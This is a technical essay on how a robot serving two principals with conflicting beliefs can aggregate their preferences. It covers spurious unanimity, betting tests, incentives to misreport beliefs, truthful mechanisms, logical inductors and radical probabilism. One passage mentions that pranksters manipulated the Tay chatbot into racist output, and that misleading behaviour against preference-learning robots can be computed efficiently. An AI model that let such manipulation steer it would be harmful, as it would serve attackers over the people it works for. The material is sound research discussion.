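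Each of them also thinks the plan is bad for the other. By Alice's beliefs, the bet raises her expected utility from 20 to 27 and lowers Bob's from 20 to 3. If each cared about the other's utility even half as much as their own, both would prefer to split the cake.

### Spurious unanimity

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) gives the example of a poor country considering a bridge to a richer, fast-modernising neighbour. An international organisation will pay for the bridge, and everyone in the country wants it. Some of them expect foreign goods and visitors to end their country's old way of life, which they would welcome. The rest expect only a little extra trade, which would make life more convenient and leave the old ways intact.

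Mongin thinks this unanimity gives the organisation no reason to build. An outside observer needs reasons to prefer the bridge, and she must take them from the people concerned if she wants to avoid imposing her own views. Their preferences alone are not reasons, and the reasons behind those preferences contradict each other. She therefore has no basis yet for deciding, but this doesn't show that the bridge is a bad idea.

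Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make life more convenient. One group wants to be rid of the old ways and tolerates the convenience, while the other wants the convenience and tolerates the loss. Mongin calls this agreement spurious too. That seems to go too far, because many political compromises have this form, and the people who make them need not be mistaken about anything.

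The objection is stronger where beliefs conflict. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5. A man who gives himself a probability q of winning expects q − 5(1 − q), which is above zero only if q is more than 5/6. Both can want the duel only if their probabilities of winning add up to more than 5/3, when they should add up to 1. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society cannot use the duellists' agreement to justify the duel, though they don't argue that society should stop it.

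### Why a group cannot have everything

A group might try to avoid spurious agreement by settling what it believes and what it wants separately, then maximising expected utility. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved that the choices of such a group cannot always be Pareto optimal by its members' own beliefs unless a single member dictates the group's beliefs. Their proof assumes that the group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, that its utilities depend only on the members' utilities, and that the group adopts any belief all its members share.

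The cake example shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose Alice and Bob, as a group, settle on a probability of 1/2 for red. Whatever its utility function, the group must then be indifferent between the bet and its reverse, which gives a red cake to Bob and a green one to Alice, because under either bet each person gets the cake with probability 1/2. Yet Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet and only 3 from its reverse.

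If the group gives red a probability above 1/2, it prefers the bet to its reverse only if it would rather Alice had the cake than Bob. The same reasoning applies to any two outcomes that Alice and Bob rank in opposite ways, so the group must side with Alice in every conflict. If the probability is below 1/2, it must always side with Bob. A group that compromises on the probability of red therefore can't also compromise between Alice's and Bob's aims.

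Mongin's 1995 theorem, which rules out a single prior and utility function for the robot, does not assume separate procedures. If an observer who maximises expected utility only has to respect unanimous strict preferences, then under some technical conditions one person dictates either her probabilities or her utilities. If she must also share any unanimous indifference, and prefer an option whenever at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, then under similar conditions no such observer can exist. The proof works only if she must respect at least one spurious agreement as well as a genuine one.

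Mongin reports that most writers respond by keeping expected utility for the observer and giving up the Pareto principle. The policy with shifting weights instead remains Pareto optimal but gives up Hylland and Zeckhauser's separation of beliefs from values, because the robot judges Alice's prospects by her beliefs and Bob's by his, and news about the cake's colour changes whose aims the robot serves.

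The policy also drops Mongin's requirement that the observer value each outcome the same way in every state of the world. With equal starting weights, the robot can therefore act as though red had probability 1/2 and still prefer the bet to its reverse.

### Respecting agreement only where beliefs match

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler instead weaken the Pareto principle. They call an alternative a lottery if everyone agrees on the probability of each of its outcomes. Their condition requires society to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is, but does not require it to respect any other agreement.

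If everyone maximises expected utility and events can be divided as finely as one likes, this condition holds exactly when society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. Further conditions rule out negative weights.

The result about utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem. To see why the condition also constrains beliefs, suppose Alice and Bob both give rain a probability of 1/2. One policy splits the cake if it rains and throws it away if it doesn't. Another does the reverse. Alice and Bob are indifferent between these policies, so society must be too. Since society would rather split the cake than waste it, it must also give rain a probability of 1/2.

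With equal weights on both beliefs and utilities, society values the split at 20 and the bet at 15, so it splits the cake whatever its colour. If the first cake is red, society updates its averaged prior and puts the chance that the next one is red at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Alice's good forecast gives her more influence over society's beliefs but not over who gets the cake, so society splits the next cake as well.

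Averaging has the drawback that Acme's board discovered, which is that updating each opinion and then averaging gives a different result from averaging first and then updating. Dietrich (2021) shows in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that if a method is continuous, meets a minimal Pareto condition, and gives the group preferences that always follow expected utility and Bayes' rule, then it must combine utilities linearly and beliefs geometrically.

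Society could also keep a set of priors instead of choosing one probability. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), each prior in the set is a weighted average of the individuals' priors. For the cake, every such average lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and with equal weights on utilities, the split beats the bet at all of them.

Another way to weaken the Pareto principle is to apply it only when people have the same tastes, even if their beliefs differ. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies one such condition, adapted from Danan and colleagues (2016). Such a condition covers Acme's board, whose members all want the firm to make money, but not Alice and Bob, who each want the cake.

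### Telling a bet from a venture

People who disagree about the facts can still make agreements that don't depend on the disagreement. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, describe a computer scientist, Agnes, whose company would earn $10 million if it succeeded and lose the $1 million invested if it failed. She thinks success is 90% likely but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, thinks it is 30% likely. He puts up the $1 million in return for half the profit, and expects to gain 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $0.8 million. Both would still want the deal if they agreed on any probability of success above 1/6.

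Their no-betting condition therefore requires that everyone involved prefer the new plan under their own beliefs, and that there be some single belief under which they would all prefer it. The company passes and the bet on the cake fails. A swap of apples for bananas between people who like different fruit also passes, because it doesn't depend on their beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues accept trade based on tastes because, unlike beliefs, tastes cannot be wrong.

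They also prove that no shared belief can justify a plan if and only if, for some set of weights on the people, the plan doesn't raise the weighted sum of their utilities in any state of the world. The cake bet meets this condition with equal weights, since the sum is 15 with the bet and 20 with the split whether the cake is red or green. The sum at the start of this section can therefore support the objection without comparing Alice's utility with Bob's. If all of Alice's utilities were twice as large, weights of 1/3 for her and 2/3 for Bob would give the same conclusion.

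An outsider can apply this test without knowing what anyone believes. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator who asks a pension fund and an investment bank to produce a single set of probabilities under which both would gain from a proposed trade.

A productive venture can still include a bet that the test misses. Suppose Agnes becomes willing to risk $1 million, and she and Barry add a side bet. He pays her $1 million if the company succeeds, and she pays him $1 million if it fails. By their own beliefs, she expects to gain $0.8 million and he expects to gain $0.4 million, though no shared belief would make both want the bet. Compared with having no company, the whole package passes the test at any shared probability of success above 1/7. The side bet fails the test only when the package is compared with having the company alone. Pareto-optimal policies include such side bets wherever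 both principals expect to gain from them.

The test also depends on which possibilities the parties list. Suppose we add a rule to the robot's policy that if the cake is blue, Alice and Bob each get a whole one. Both are certain the cake isn't blue, so the rule doesn't change what either expects to get. But the policy now passes, because if they both thought blue was 50% likely and red and green 25% each, they would each expect 22.5, more than the 20 from a split. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They still allow beliefs that none of the parties holds, arguing that if one party must be wrong, all of them may be.

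Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, consider only beliefs that lie between those of the parties. They begin with a bet between the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson, who developed the theory of syndicates, about whether a pillow had natural stuffing. Stiglitz thought this was 90% likely, and Wilson thought it was 10% likely. They had to cut the pillow open to find out. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would spend $50 replacing the pillow. Each expected to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35, though together they were certain to lose $50.

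Brunnermeier and colleagues call a plan belief-neutral inefficient if, under every belief in this range, some alternative would make one person better off and nobody worse off. The alternative may vary with the belief. Under Stiglitz's beliefs, the bet transferred an expected $80 from Wilson to him and destroyed a pillow, so a direct payment of $80 that left the pillow intact would have been better. Under Wilson's beliefs, the better alternative was a payment from Stiglitz to Wilson.

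The bet on the cake is inefficient in this sense too. If red is 90% likely, the bet is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob. A robot that gave Alice the whole cake with probability 0.7 and split it otherwise would give her the same expected 27 but raise Bob's to 6. This depends on half a cake being worth more than half as much as a whole one. If half a cake were worth 15 instead of 20, the bet and the split would have the same total expected value under every belief. The bet would then only move utility from one person to the other, so it would no longer be belief-neutral inefficient, though it would still fail the no-betting test.

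Sometimes the belief-neutral test is inconclusive. Suppose removing a poisonous pillow had been worth $100 and Wilson had been 90% sure that this one was poisonous. The bet's total value would then have been positive under his beliefs and negative under Stiglitz's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise planners not to intervene in such cases. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) builds on their work by analysing which beliefs a planner should use if she worries that everyone's are distorted.

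Brunnermeier and colleagues intend their test for cases where the planner has evidence of distorted beliefs, such as overconfidence. They accept that rational people might have different priors, but they set aside that case, which the theorem about shifting weights is meant to address.

### Can both of them be reasonable?

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same prior, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of their current probabilities for an event, those probabilities must be equal. This holds even if the two people have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

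To see why, suppose it is common knowledge that Alice gives red a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1, and let C be everything that is common knowledge between them. Any evidence Alice could have had that is consistent with C must lead her to 0.9, or her figure would not be common knowledge. The prior probability of red given C is an average over those possibilities, so it must also be 0.9. The same argument applied to Bob's evidence makes it 0.1. A single prior cannot give both values, but there is no contradiction if Alice and Bob started with different priors.

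An example from Mongin shows how talking can produce agreement. An urn contains black and white balls, with, say, one in ten white. Alice and Bob each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then states the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even. If Alice drew white, the number is even only if Bob did too, so she says 10%. If he also says 10%, each can infer that the other drew white, and both move to 100%.

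Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and have already responded to them in this way. If Alice and Bob still disagree about the cake, different evidence alone can't explain it. They must have different priors, have updated incorrectly, or lack common knowledge of some other part of each other's reasoning, such as what evidence each might have seen.

Researchers disagree about whether different priors are a mistake. Brunnermeier and colleagues cite the economist Stephen Morris for the view that rational people may differ in their priors just as they differ in their attitudes to risk. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa and colleagues say they know of no objective way to measure the chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel next year, but they think people can still argue sensibly about it, and that two incompatible figures cannot both be right.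 Even if Alice and Bob each reasoned faultlessly from their priors, the objection to their bet still holds, because it requires only that one of them be wrong. In a long series of cakes, the proportion of red ones could not be close to both 90% and 10%.

The urn also shows that shared beliefs are not always a safe basis for agreement. Before Alice and Bob compare notes, each thinks there is a 90% chance that the number of white balls is odd. They would agree to bet the cake on this, for the same reason, and they would certainly lose it. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, use this problem, known as complementary ignorance, to object to the restricted Pareto condition of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler.

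Pivato and Tchouante would rather settle utilities and beliefs separately, because how to weigh people's welfare is an ethical question and what to believe is not. They derive a weighted sum of utilities from agreement about policies whose outcomes depend on events to which people with very different beliefs assign almost the same probability. Alice and Bob might disagree about tomorrow's temperature, but both would put the chance that its tenth decimal digit is even very close to 1/2. Society's beliefs can then be settled by other methods. Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem doesn't rule out this separation, because Pivato and Tchouante do not require society to respect every unanimous preference.

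### Judging by their own lights

All these tests are for an outsider evaluating a plan for other people, but Alice and Bob have no outsider to satisfy. Each would choose the bet over the even split, and learning that no single belief supports both choices need not change Alice's mind, because she already thinks Bob is wrong. Critch points out that as long as the robot could settle another bet that both principals want, its policy is not Pareto optimal, so they would miss gains they both expect.

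This reply is compatible with Mongin's distinction between the Pareto principle, which concerns what an observer should prefer, and the democratic idea that a decision is legitimate because the people affected made it. Alice and Bob may be entitled to adopt the bet even if their agreement doesn't make it a good plan.

Preventing the bet may also be difficult. If the robot splits the cake, Alice and Bob can bet their halves on its colour and reach the same result. A rule against the bet would have to cover what they do with their shares afterwards.

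Rejecting a spurious agreement can also leave people with something worse. Suppose each duellist thinks he is 90% likely to win. Each expects 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 from the duel, so neither will agree to go home. Then someone proposes that they shoot at targets instead, with the winner gaining 1 and the loser losing 1. If each is also 90% confident of winning this contest, he expects 0.8 from it and prefers it to the duel. This agreement would be as spurious as the agreement to fight, but under any single belief the total value is −4 for the duel and zero for the contest.

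Critch and Russell similarly worry that two nations unable to agree on a policy for a shared AI system would race to build rival systems, leaving less time to make either one safe. A shared system that settled bets between them might be the only arrangement both preferred to racing.

The parties' own beliefs are a weaker justification for a bet when other people bear the losses. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* finds the case for restricting bets most compelling for institutions that manage other people's money, such as retirement funds. Nations that share an AI system are in a similar position. If two governments let the system's policy depend on which of them forecasts better, the citizens of the country that forecasts worse will lose influence over the system, including those who never believed their government's forecasts.

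## Will the parties report honestly and keep to the agreement?

To compute a Pareto-optimal policy for Alice and Bob, the robot needs to know what each believes and wants, and how much weight each starts with. It has to get this information from them, and each can gain by misleading it. Once the robot has seen the cake, one of them will also regret agreeing to the bet.

### Choosing the starting weights

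Pareto optimality doesn't determine the starting weights, because even a policy that ignores one principal can be Pareto optimal, as Critch notes. Each party will reject any policy that it expects to be worse than what it could get without an agreement. This often leaves a range of acceptable policies, and the parties then need another rule for choosing one.

The mathematician John Nash proposed such a rule in 1950. It picks the policy with the largest product of the parties' gains over their outside options. Doubling all of Alice's utilities would double every product, so the choice doesn't depend on the scale she uses. If Alice and Bob would each get 20 without an agreement, the rule picks the bet, where they each gain 7 and the product is 49.

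The rule gives Alice a reason to exaggerate her outside option, a problem that Critch also raises. Suppose she falsely claims to have another offer worth 28. The rule then gives her the whole cake if it is red. If it is green, the robot splits it with probability 0.64 and otherwise gives it all to Bob. Alice expects about 28.28 and Bob expects 21.25. If she claimed more than about 28.56, no policy could give her that much and still give Bob 20, so they would reach no agreement.

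*A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) shows that people can gain by exaggerating their utilities even if the parties rescale all utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and weight them equally. The rescaling prevents anyone from gaining by multiplying their utilities. But unless one person has all the weight, people have an incentive to report 1 for their favourite option and 0 for their least favourite, even when their true values are less extreme.

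One conference reviewer of Desai and colleagues' paper doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality. In the reviewer's experience, people often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that favours someone else.

### What Alice gains by hiding her confidence

Suppose Alice and Bob have agreed on equal weights and the robot knows their utilities. The robot asks each of them how likely the cake is to be red. Bob truthfully says 10%. Alice believes 90% but says 50%.

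| Colour | Alice's weight if she says 90% | Result | Alice's weight if she says 50% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.90 | All to Alice | 0.83 | All to Alice |
| Green | 0.10 | All to Bob | 0.36 | Split |

By her true beliefs, the lie raises Alice's expected utility from 27 to 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. By his own, Bob's falls from 27 to 0.9 × 20 = 18. Any report between 20% and 55% would have the same effect. An honest report gives Alice a weight of 0.9 after red, but any weight above 2/3 would get her the whole cake. Reporting a lower probability of red lets her trade the weight she doesn't need after red for weight she can use after green.

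A party gains priority by supplying a model that explains the observations well, but this doesn't always make honesty its best choice. Alice wants cake, and extra weight is useless to her unless it changes what the robot does. Another reviewer of Desai and colleagues' paper thought that the scheme "eliminates the problem of cheating" because it rewards good models with priority. This would be right if Alice wanted to maximise the expected logarithm of the ratio of her weight to Bob's, which is 1.76 if she is honest and 1.39 if she says 50%.

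The temptation to misreport can remain even with a longer series of cakes. With two cakes, an honest Alice expects 54.9 in total. If she says 50% for both, she gets all of the second cake unless both are green, and she expects 29 + 0.99 × 30 = 58.7. Bob's total falls from 54.9 to 42.3.

Bob can lie in the same way. The table gives Alice's true expected utility from one cake, followed by Bob's.

| | Bob says 10% | Bob says 50% |
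|---|---|---|
| Alice says 90% | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice says 50% | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Alice does better by reporting 50% than by telling the truth, whatever Bob reports, and the same is true for Bob. If both lie, the robot always splits the cake, and they lose all the expected gain from betting.

Lying is riskier for Alice if she doesn't know what Bob will say. If he said 40%, an honest report would still get her the whole red cake and an expected 27, but a report of 50% would lead to an even split worth 20. Critch's theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs, which removes this risk. Bob would then know that Alice was lying and could refuse to sign, though he might be unable to prove the lie.

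When the parties can divide the prize in any proportion, each can gain by misreporting their beliefs, even slightly. Suppose Alice and Bob share $100, with equal weights and logarithmic utility, and Alice thinks the chance of red is 90% while Bob thinks it is 10%. If both are honest, Alice gets $90 after red and $10 after green. If only Bob is honest, her best report is about 63%, which gets her $86 after red and $29 after green. If each responds optimally to the other's report, Alice says 75% and Bob says 25%. Whoever is right then gets $75, and both would have preferred the honest division. *Equilibrium in risk-sharing games* (2014) finds the same pattern in a model with any number of people. Whenever people in the model have something to trade, they misreport their beliefs and so share risk less efficiently.

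### Rules that make honesty pay

Economists can already get honest forecasts from people who have no stake in how the forecasts are used. They pay forecasters by a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier penalty, under which forecasters earn the highest expected score by reporting their true beliefs.

The robot could fine Alice and Bob each 17 units of utility multiplied by their Brier penalty. Alice's smallest useful lie is to say 55%, which gains her 2 units of cake but raises her expected fine by about 2.1. Honesty is now the better choice, and each principal expects about 25.5 units after the fine. That is better than an even split, but it isn't Pareto optimal, because both would prefer the bet without the fines. The figure of 17 also depends on what Alice and Bob believe, which the robot was trying to find out.

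It is much harder to make honesty in everyone's interest whatever they believe and want. In *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, Bahel and Sprumont (2020) study rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting their beliefs or utilities, whatever the others report. They prove that any such rule that always picks a plan that is Pareto optimal by people's own beliefs must be a dictatorship, in which one person always gets their favourite plan.

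A rule is truthful if nobody can gain by lying. If a truthful rule picks a plan whenever everyone ranks it first, it must always pick somebody's favourite, so it can't choose a compromise that nobody ranks first. Suppose a city council is choosing a site for an airport. Ann values site A at 1, site B at 0.99 and site C at 0. Bob values C at 1, B at 0.99 and A at 0. Both like B almost as much as their favourite, but a rule that chose B here would also have to choose it when both liked it only slightly more than their worst site, and one of them could then gain by lying. A truthful rule can share power only by letting events, such as the result of a horse race, determine whose favourite it picks. If Ann and Bob each have a real chance of losing, both would be better off with a good enough compromise.

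One of these truthful rules comes close to the bet on the cake. By default, Bob decides who gets a red cake and Alice decides who gets a green one. They swap if Alice says that red is more likely and Bob says that green is. Neither can gain by lying, because they report only which colour they think more likely, and a swap gives each of them the colour they named. Alice and Bob each expect 27 with the swap and 3 without it. But this rule never splits a cake. If both thought red was 55% likely, they would not swap, and Alice would expect 13.5 and Bob 16.5, whereas an even split would be worth 20 to each.

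Bahel and Sprumont's theorem covers rules that use no payments and must work for every ranking of at least three outcomes. It doesn't rule out a truthful and Pareto-optimal rule for the cake alone, where everyone already knows that Alice and Bob each want as much of it as possible.

People may also fail to see that a rule rewards honesty. Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, require that the worst result of being honest be at least as good as the best result of lying. They prove that only dictatorships meet this requirement, even if the only other condition is that the rule choose a plan everyone ranks first. The swap rule fails this test when Ann doesn't know what Bob wants. If she is honest, he might turn out to want the site she likes least, and if she lies, he might turn out to want her favourite.

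Money helps, but the parties can still have reasons to lie. Suppose Bob values a share at $0.40, Alice values it at $0.70, and neither knows the other's figure. They should trade, but any rule for setting the price gives one of them a reason to lie. As *SBBA* (2016) explains, if the price would be $0.55, Bob can raise it by claiming that the share is worth $0.625 to him, and Alice will still want to buy. *Neural Double Auction Mechanism* (2024) describes Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's general 1983 result that no rule can simultaneously ensure honesty, make every worthwhile trade, leave nobody worse off for taking part and balance its budget. One standard method gives up the balanced budget. Alice pays $0.40, Bob receives $0.70, and an outsider supplies the missing $0.30, the same amount that a bookie could have made from their disagreement.

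Betting has the same limits. In *The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering*, Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan (2017) prove that no betting scheme can be truthful, voluntary and Pareto optimal without sometimes losing money for its operator. Earlier truthful schemes left people with a lot of money they still wanted to bet with one another. The double clinching auction is also truthful, and it left far less of this money unbet in simulations with data from real forecasting contests.

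Another approach is to learn what people want from actions that matter to them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people work, infers their preferences, and then acts to maximise the sum of their rewards. People can mislead such a robot by acting as though they like something more than they do. The researchers compare this to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which pranksters taught to make racist remarks in less than a day in 2016 by sending it extreme messages. They also show that, for a widely used family of learning methods, a computer can find the most effective misleading behaviour in polynomial time.

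If the work has real consequences, however, people who mislead the robot lose some of the reward they would have earned. Suppose rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, and people care more than M times as much about the rewards from their own work as about those from the robot's. If they act against their real preferences, they lose at least one unit from their own work, which matters more to them than anything the robot could add. A smaller loss can also discourage lying. When three people vote on three options, the share of possible preferences that give a voter a reason to lie falls from a third to a ninth if the direct consequences of the vote count as much as the result.

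Recent work addresses parts of the problem. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers AI models trained on several people's judgements of their outputs. It calls a training method strategyproof if nobody can expect to get a model they like better by giving judgements that misrepresent their preferences. A looser version allows a small gain from lying. These definitions cover people's preferences but not their beliefs about the world. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) lets each party judge its prospects by its own beliefs, which change as information comes out. But the designer evaluates the results by its own probabilities, whereas Critch's robot judges each principal's prospects by that principal's beliefs.

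### Information worth paying for

Alice and Bob may have useful information as well as opinions. Suppose a cake is in one of two boxes, and Bob has seen which one. The robot can open only one box and will split whatever it finds between them. Each expects 10 if Bob keeps quiet, but each gets 20 if he tells the robot where the cake is.

Bob could demand more than half the cake in return for naming the box. If the robot gave him the whole cake with probability 1/2 and split it otherwise, he would expect 25 and Alice would still expect 10, so she would gain from any deal slightly better for her than this one. In Critch's terms, she would be giving up weight in exchange for information, and in this limiting deal her weight would fall from 1/2 to 1/3. Bob has no reason to name the wrong box, because he would get no cake either. But if they were about to bet on a cake's colour and he had already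 seen it, he would have a reason to mislead her.

Critch suggests that each party could state its belief as a function of the other's, and the parties could then look for a stable pair, meaning two beliefs that fit both functions. Suppose Alice would move halfway from 90% towards Bob's figure, and Bob halfway from 10% towards hers. The only stable pair is about 63% for Alice and 37% for Bob. With equal starting weights, a red cake then raises Alice's weight only to 0.63, so the robot splits the cake and the bet disappears. Critch notes that there may be several stable pairs. If Alice and Bob each adopted the other's figure, for example, any probability they shared would be stable, and the method gives no way to choose one.

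### When the loser wants to leave

Once the cake turned out to be red, Bob would withdraw if he could get anything by doing so. Critch and Russell hope that making the bets in contracts explicit will lead to more successful negotiations, but only if the parties remain willing to honour a contract after its bets are settled.

If the parties can't bind themselves, they can still make a smaller bet. Suppose either of them can withdraw after seeing the colour and get something worth d, where d is at most 20. After a red cake, the robot has to give Bob an expected utility of at least d to keep him in the agreement. It can do this by splitting the cake with probability d/20 and otherwise giving it all to Alice, who then gets 30 − d/2 on average. If the robot treats Bob the same way after a green cake, each principal's expected utility beforehand is

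0.9 × (30 − d/2) + 0.1 × d = 27 − 0.35d.

If withdrawing is worth 10, each principal expects 23.5. If the loser can always insist on half the cake, each expects 20 and there is no bet left. A deposit can restore the original bet. If withdrawing is worth 10 to Bob but he forfeits a deposit he also values at 10, he gains nothing by leaving.

In *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns*, Beker and Espino characterize Pareto-optimal arrangements in economies where people have different beliefs and agreements are hard to enforce. When principals can withdraw, less influence can move to the better predictor, because a principal who can always leave with something valuable must keep getting at least that much, however badly they forecast.

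### Why a logical inductor needs no honesty

The traders in a logical inductor do not report their beliefs, and as programs they have no aims that a misleading order could serve. A program written to place misleading orders would be another trader on TradingFirm's list, and the guarantee against exploitation would cover it too if it ran in polynomial time.

The traders don't bargain over starting weights either. TradingFirm sets their coefficients, which affect how soon the prices reflect what a trader can detect but not whether the guarantee holds. A trader also can't escape its losses by placing no more orders, because it still holds the shares it has bought and owes on those it has sold.

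However, the guarantee doesn't stop someone from losing money on purpose to move a price. In the earlier example with three traders, the bull kept the price of A at $0.60 for 16 days before its money ran low. A person who benefited from a high price might write a trader like the bull and accept the losses. The budgets limit how long this can go on, because all the copies of a trader together can lose at most $1.

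## Do the parts, or the whole, have to be rational agents?

A trader in a logical inductor can be useful by following a single rule, such as buying A and selling "not not-A" whenever A is cheaper. This trader assigns no probability to A and has no utility function. By contrast, a principal in Critch's theorem must have a probability for every sequence of observations the robot might receive and a utility for every course the world might take.

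Garrabrant and colleagues note that the usual ways of combining experts also require every expert to predict what will happen next. This can hide real knowledge. Suppose a market correctly prices "yes" at $0.70 on every question, and Carol knows the answer to every tenth question for certain but has no idea about the other nine, so she says 50% on those. She gains about 0.61 in log wealth on the question she knows and loses about 0.74 in total on the others, so her wealth steadily shrinks relative to the rest of the market. If she could agree with the market price on those nine questions, she would keep the whole gain. A trader or a Kelly bettor who sees the price can do this, but a principal can't. As a principal, Carol could copy another principal's forecasts into her prior before signing, but the policy would then be Pareto optimal with respect to partly borrowed beliefs.

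### The Bayesian Law

Abram Demski's parable *The Bayesian Tyrant* (2020) is about a king who consults a prediction market. A man called the Fool makes money there without knowing anything about harvests or taxes. At first he exploits differences between the market's odds and those at a local tavern. When the king bans betting elsewhere, the Fool keeps records showing that events priced at 90% happen about 85% of the time, and he bets against such events.

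The king is disgusted that anyone can profit without bringing in outside information, so he passes a Bayesian Law. Every bet must be a Kelly bet, and every bettor must register a probability distribution in advance and revise it only by Bayes' rule. Most bettors leave. The Fool registers a distribution that treats numbers posted on a certain tree as evidence. These are odds compiled by the bettors who left, and he shares his winnings with them. He drives out some of the remaining Bayesians, and then he and the bettors who left overthrow the king.

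Demski would keep the Kelly bets, under which wealth moves between bettors by Bayes' rule, but let each bettor revise their own probabilities however they like. If Bayes' rule is the best way to revise them, the bettors who use it will get rich, but he sees no reason to expect that it is the best way.

The regret bound for Kelly bettors supports the parable's point. The bound depends only on the probability each bettor gives to each answer, however they arrived at it. Suppose a market has 100 equally rich bettors, of whom ten use Bayes' rule. Expelling the other 90 lowers the limit on how far the market can fall behind the best Bayesian over its whole life from ln 100 (about 4.6) to ln 10 (about 2.3). But if the best forecaster was among the 90, the market may fall behind her by an amount that grows without bound.

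She might be someone like the Fool. If she starts with 1% of the money, and the others keep assigning 90% probability to events that happen 85% of the time, she will typically have half the money after about 375 such events. Without her, the market loses an avoidable 0.012 per question on average.

However, the law need not exclude her. A Bayesian whose prior allowed for overconfident prices would learn to make the same correction. Any rule that forecasts the next answer from past observations matches Bayes' rule for some prior. For example, a bettor might give "yes" a probability of 1/2 on the first question, and after that always give 2/3 to a repeat of the last answer. She can register a prior that gives "yes, yes" and "no, no" 1/3 each and the two mixed pairs 1/6 each. After a "yes", conditioning gives another "yes" a probability of (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, as her rule does. She can extend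 the prior to longer sequences in the same way.

For forecasts of one answer after another, then, the law's main burden is having to write everything down in advance. It does more harm where people change their minds by thinking. A bettor may become nearly sure that a large number is prime after an hour of arithmetic, though she has observed nothing new about the world. She could list the possible results of her arithmetic as observations, but she would have to foresee them all and give each a probability. Whoever chose the proofs could also manipulate the mathematician who conditioned on them in this way. The law would also exclude the trader that compares A with "not not-A", since it has no probability distribution to register.

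### Changing one's mind without an observation

Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020) traces this freedom to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Conditionalization rests on three assumptions: that beliefs change only because of observations, that a person becomes certain of whatever she observes, and that observing E leaves all her probabilities conditional on E unchanged (rigidity). Jeffrey dropped all three but kept the requirement that beliefs be coherent at each moment. The Dutch book argument against other ways of updating doesn't refute him, because it works only against a rule fixed in advance.

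The simplest departure from Bayes' rule keeps rigidity but allows uncertain evidence. Suppose a glimpse in dim light leads Alice to set her probability for B at q, without making her certain of anything. Jeffrey's rule then gives

new probability of A = q × P(A given B) + (1 − q) × P(A given not-B).

The result can depend on the order of the updates. In the table, Alice first raises B from 50% to 60%, then raises A to 60%.

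| | A and B | A only | B only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| After setting B to 60% | 36% | 16% | 24% | 24% |
| After then setting A to 60% | 41.5% | 18.5% | 20% | 20% |
| Using two 3:2 ratios instead | 43% | 19% | 19% | 19% |

In the third row, A ends at 60% and B at 61.5%. If Alice had updated on A first, the two figures would have been swapped. Jeffrey preferred to record how strongly each piece of evidence favours one answer. In the last row, Alice multiplies the odds of B by 3/2 and then the odds of A by 3/2, which gives the same result in either order.

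An expert can therefore contribute without having a prior. In Demski's example, someone wants to know whether humans or aliens made an ancient object. A metallurgist judges her test results four times as likely if the object comes from Earth, and an anthropologist judges its style twice as likely if it doesn't. If their evidence is independent, together it favours Earth by 2 to 1, so someone who began with odds of 3 to 1 for Earth should move to 6 to 1. That person can make the update without knowing how the tests work, even if the metallurgist has no opinion about aliens.

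Rigidity, the condition that conditional beliefs stay the same, can fail too. Richard Bradley's *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* explains that Bayes' rule is appropriate when someone becomes certain of a proposition and rigidity holds. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) argues for a different rule when learning that a statement is true also changes someone's view of what makes it true. Suppose Alice learns that a cake isn't white, and its appearance also makes red seem more likely than green. Conditioning on "not white" would leave the odds of red against green unchanged. A defender of Bayes' rule would tell her to condition on the exact appearance, but Jeffrey doubted that anyone could state such an observation with certainty.

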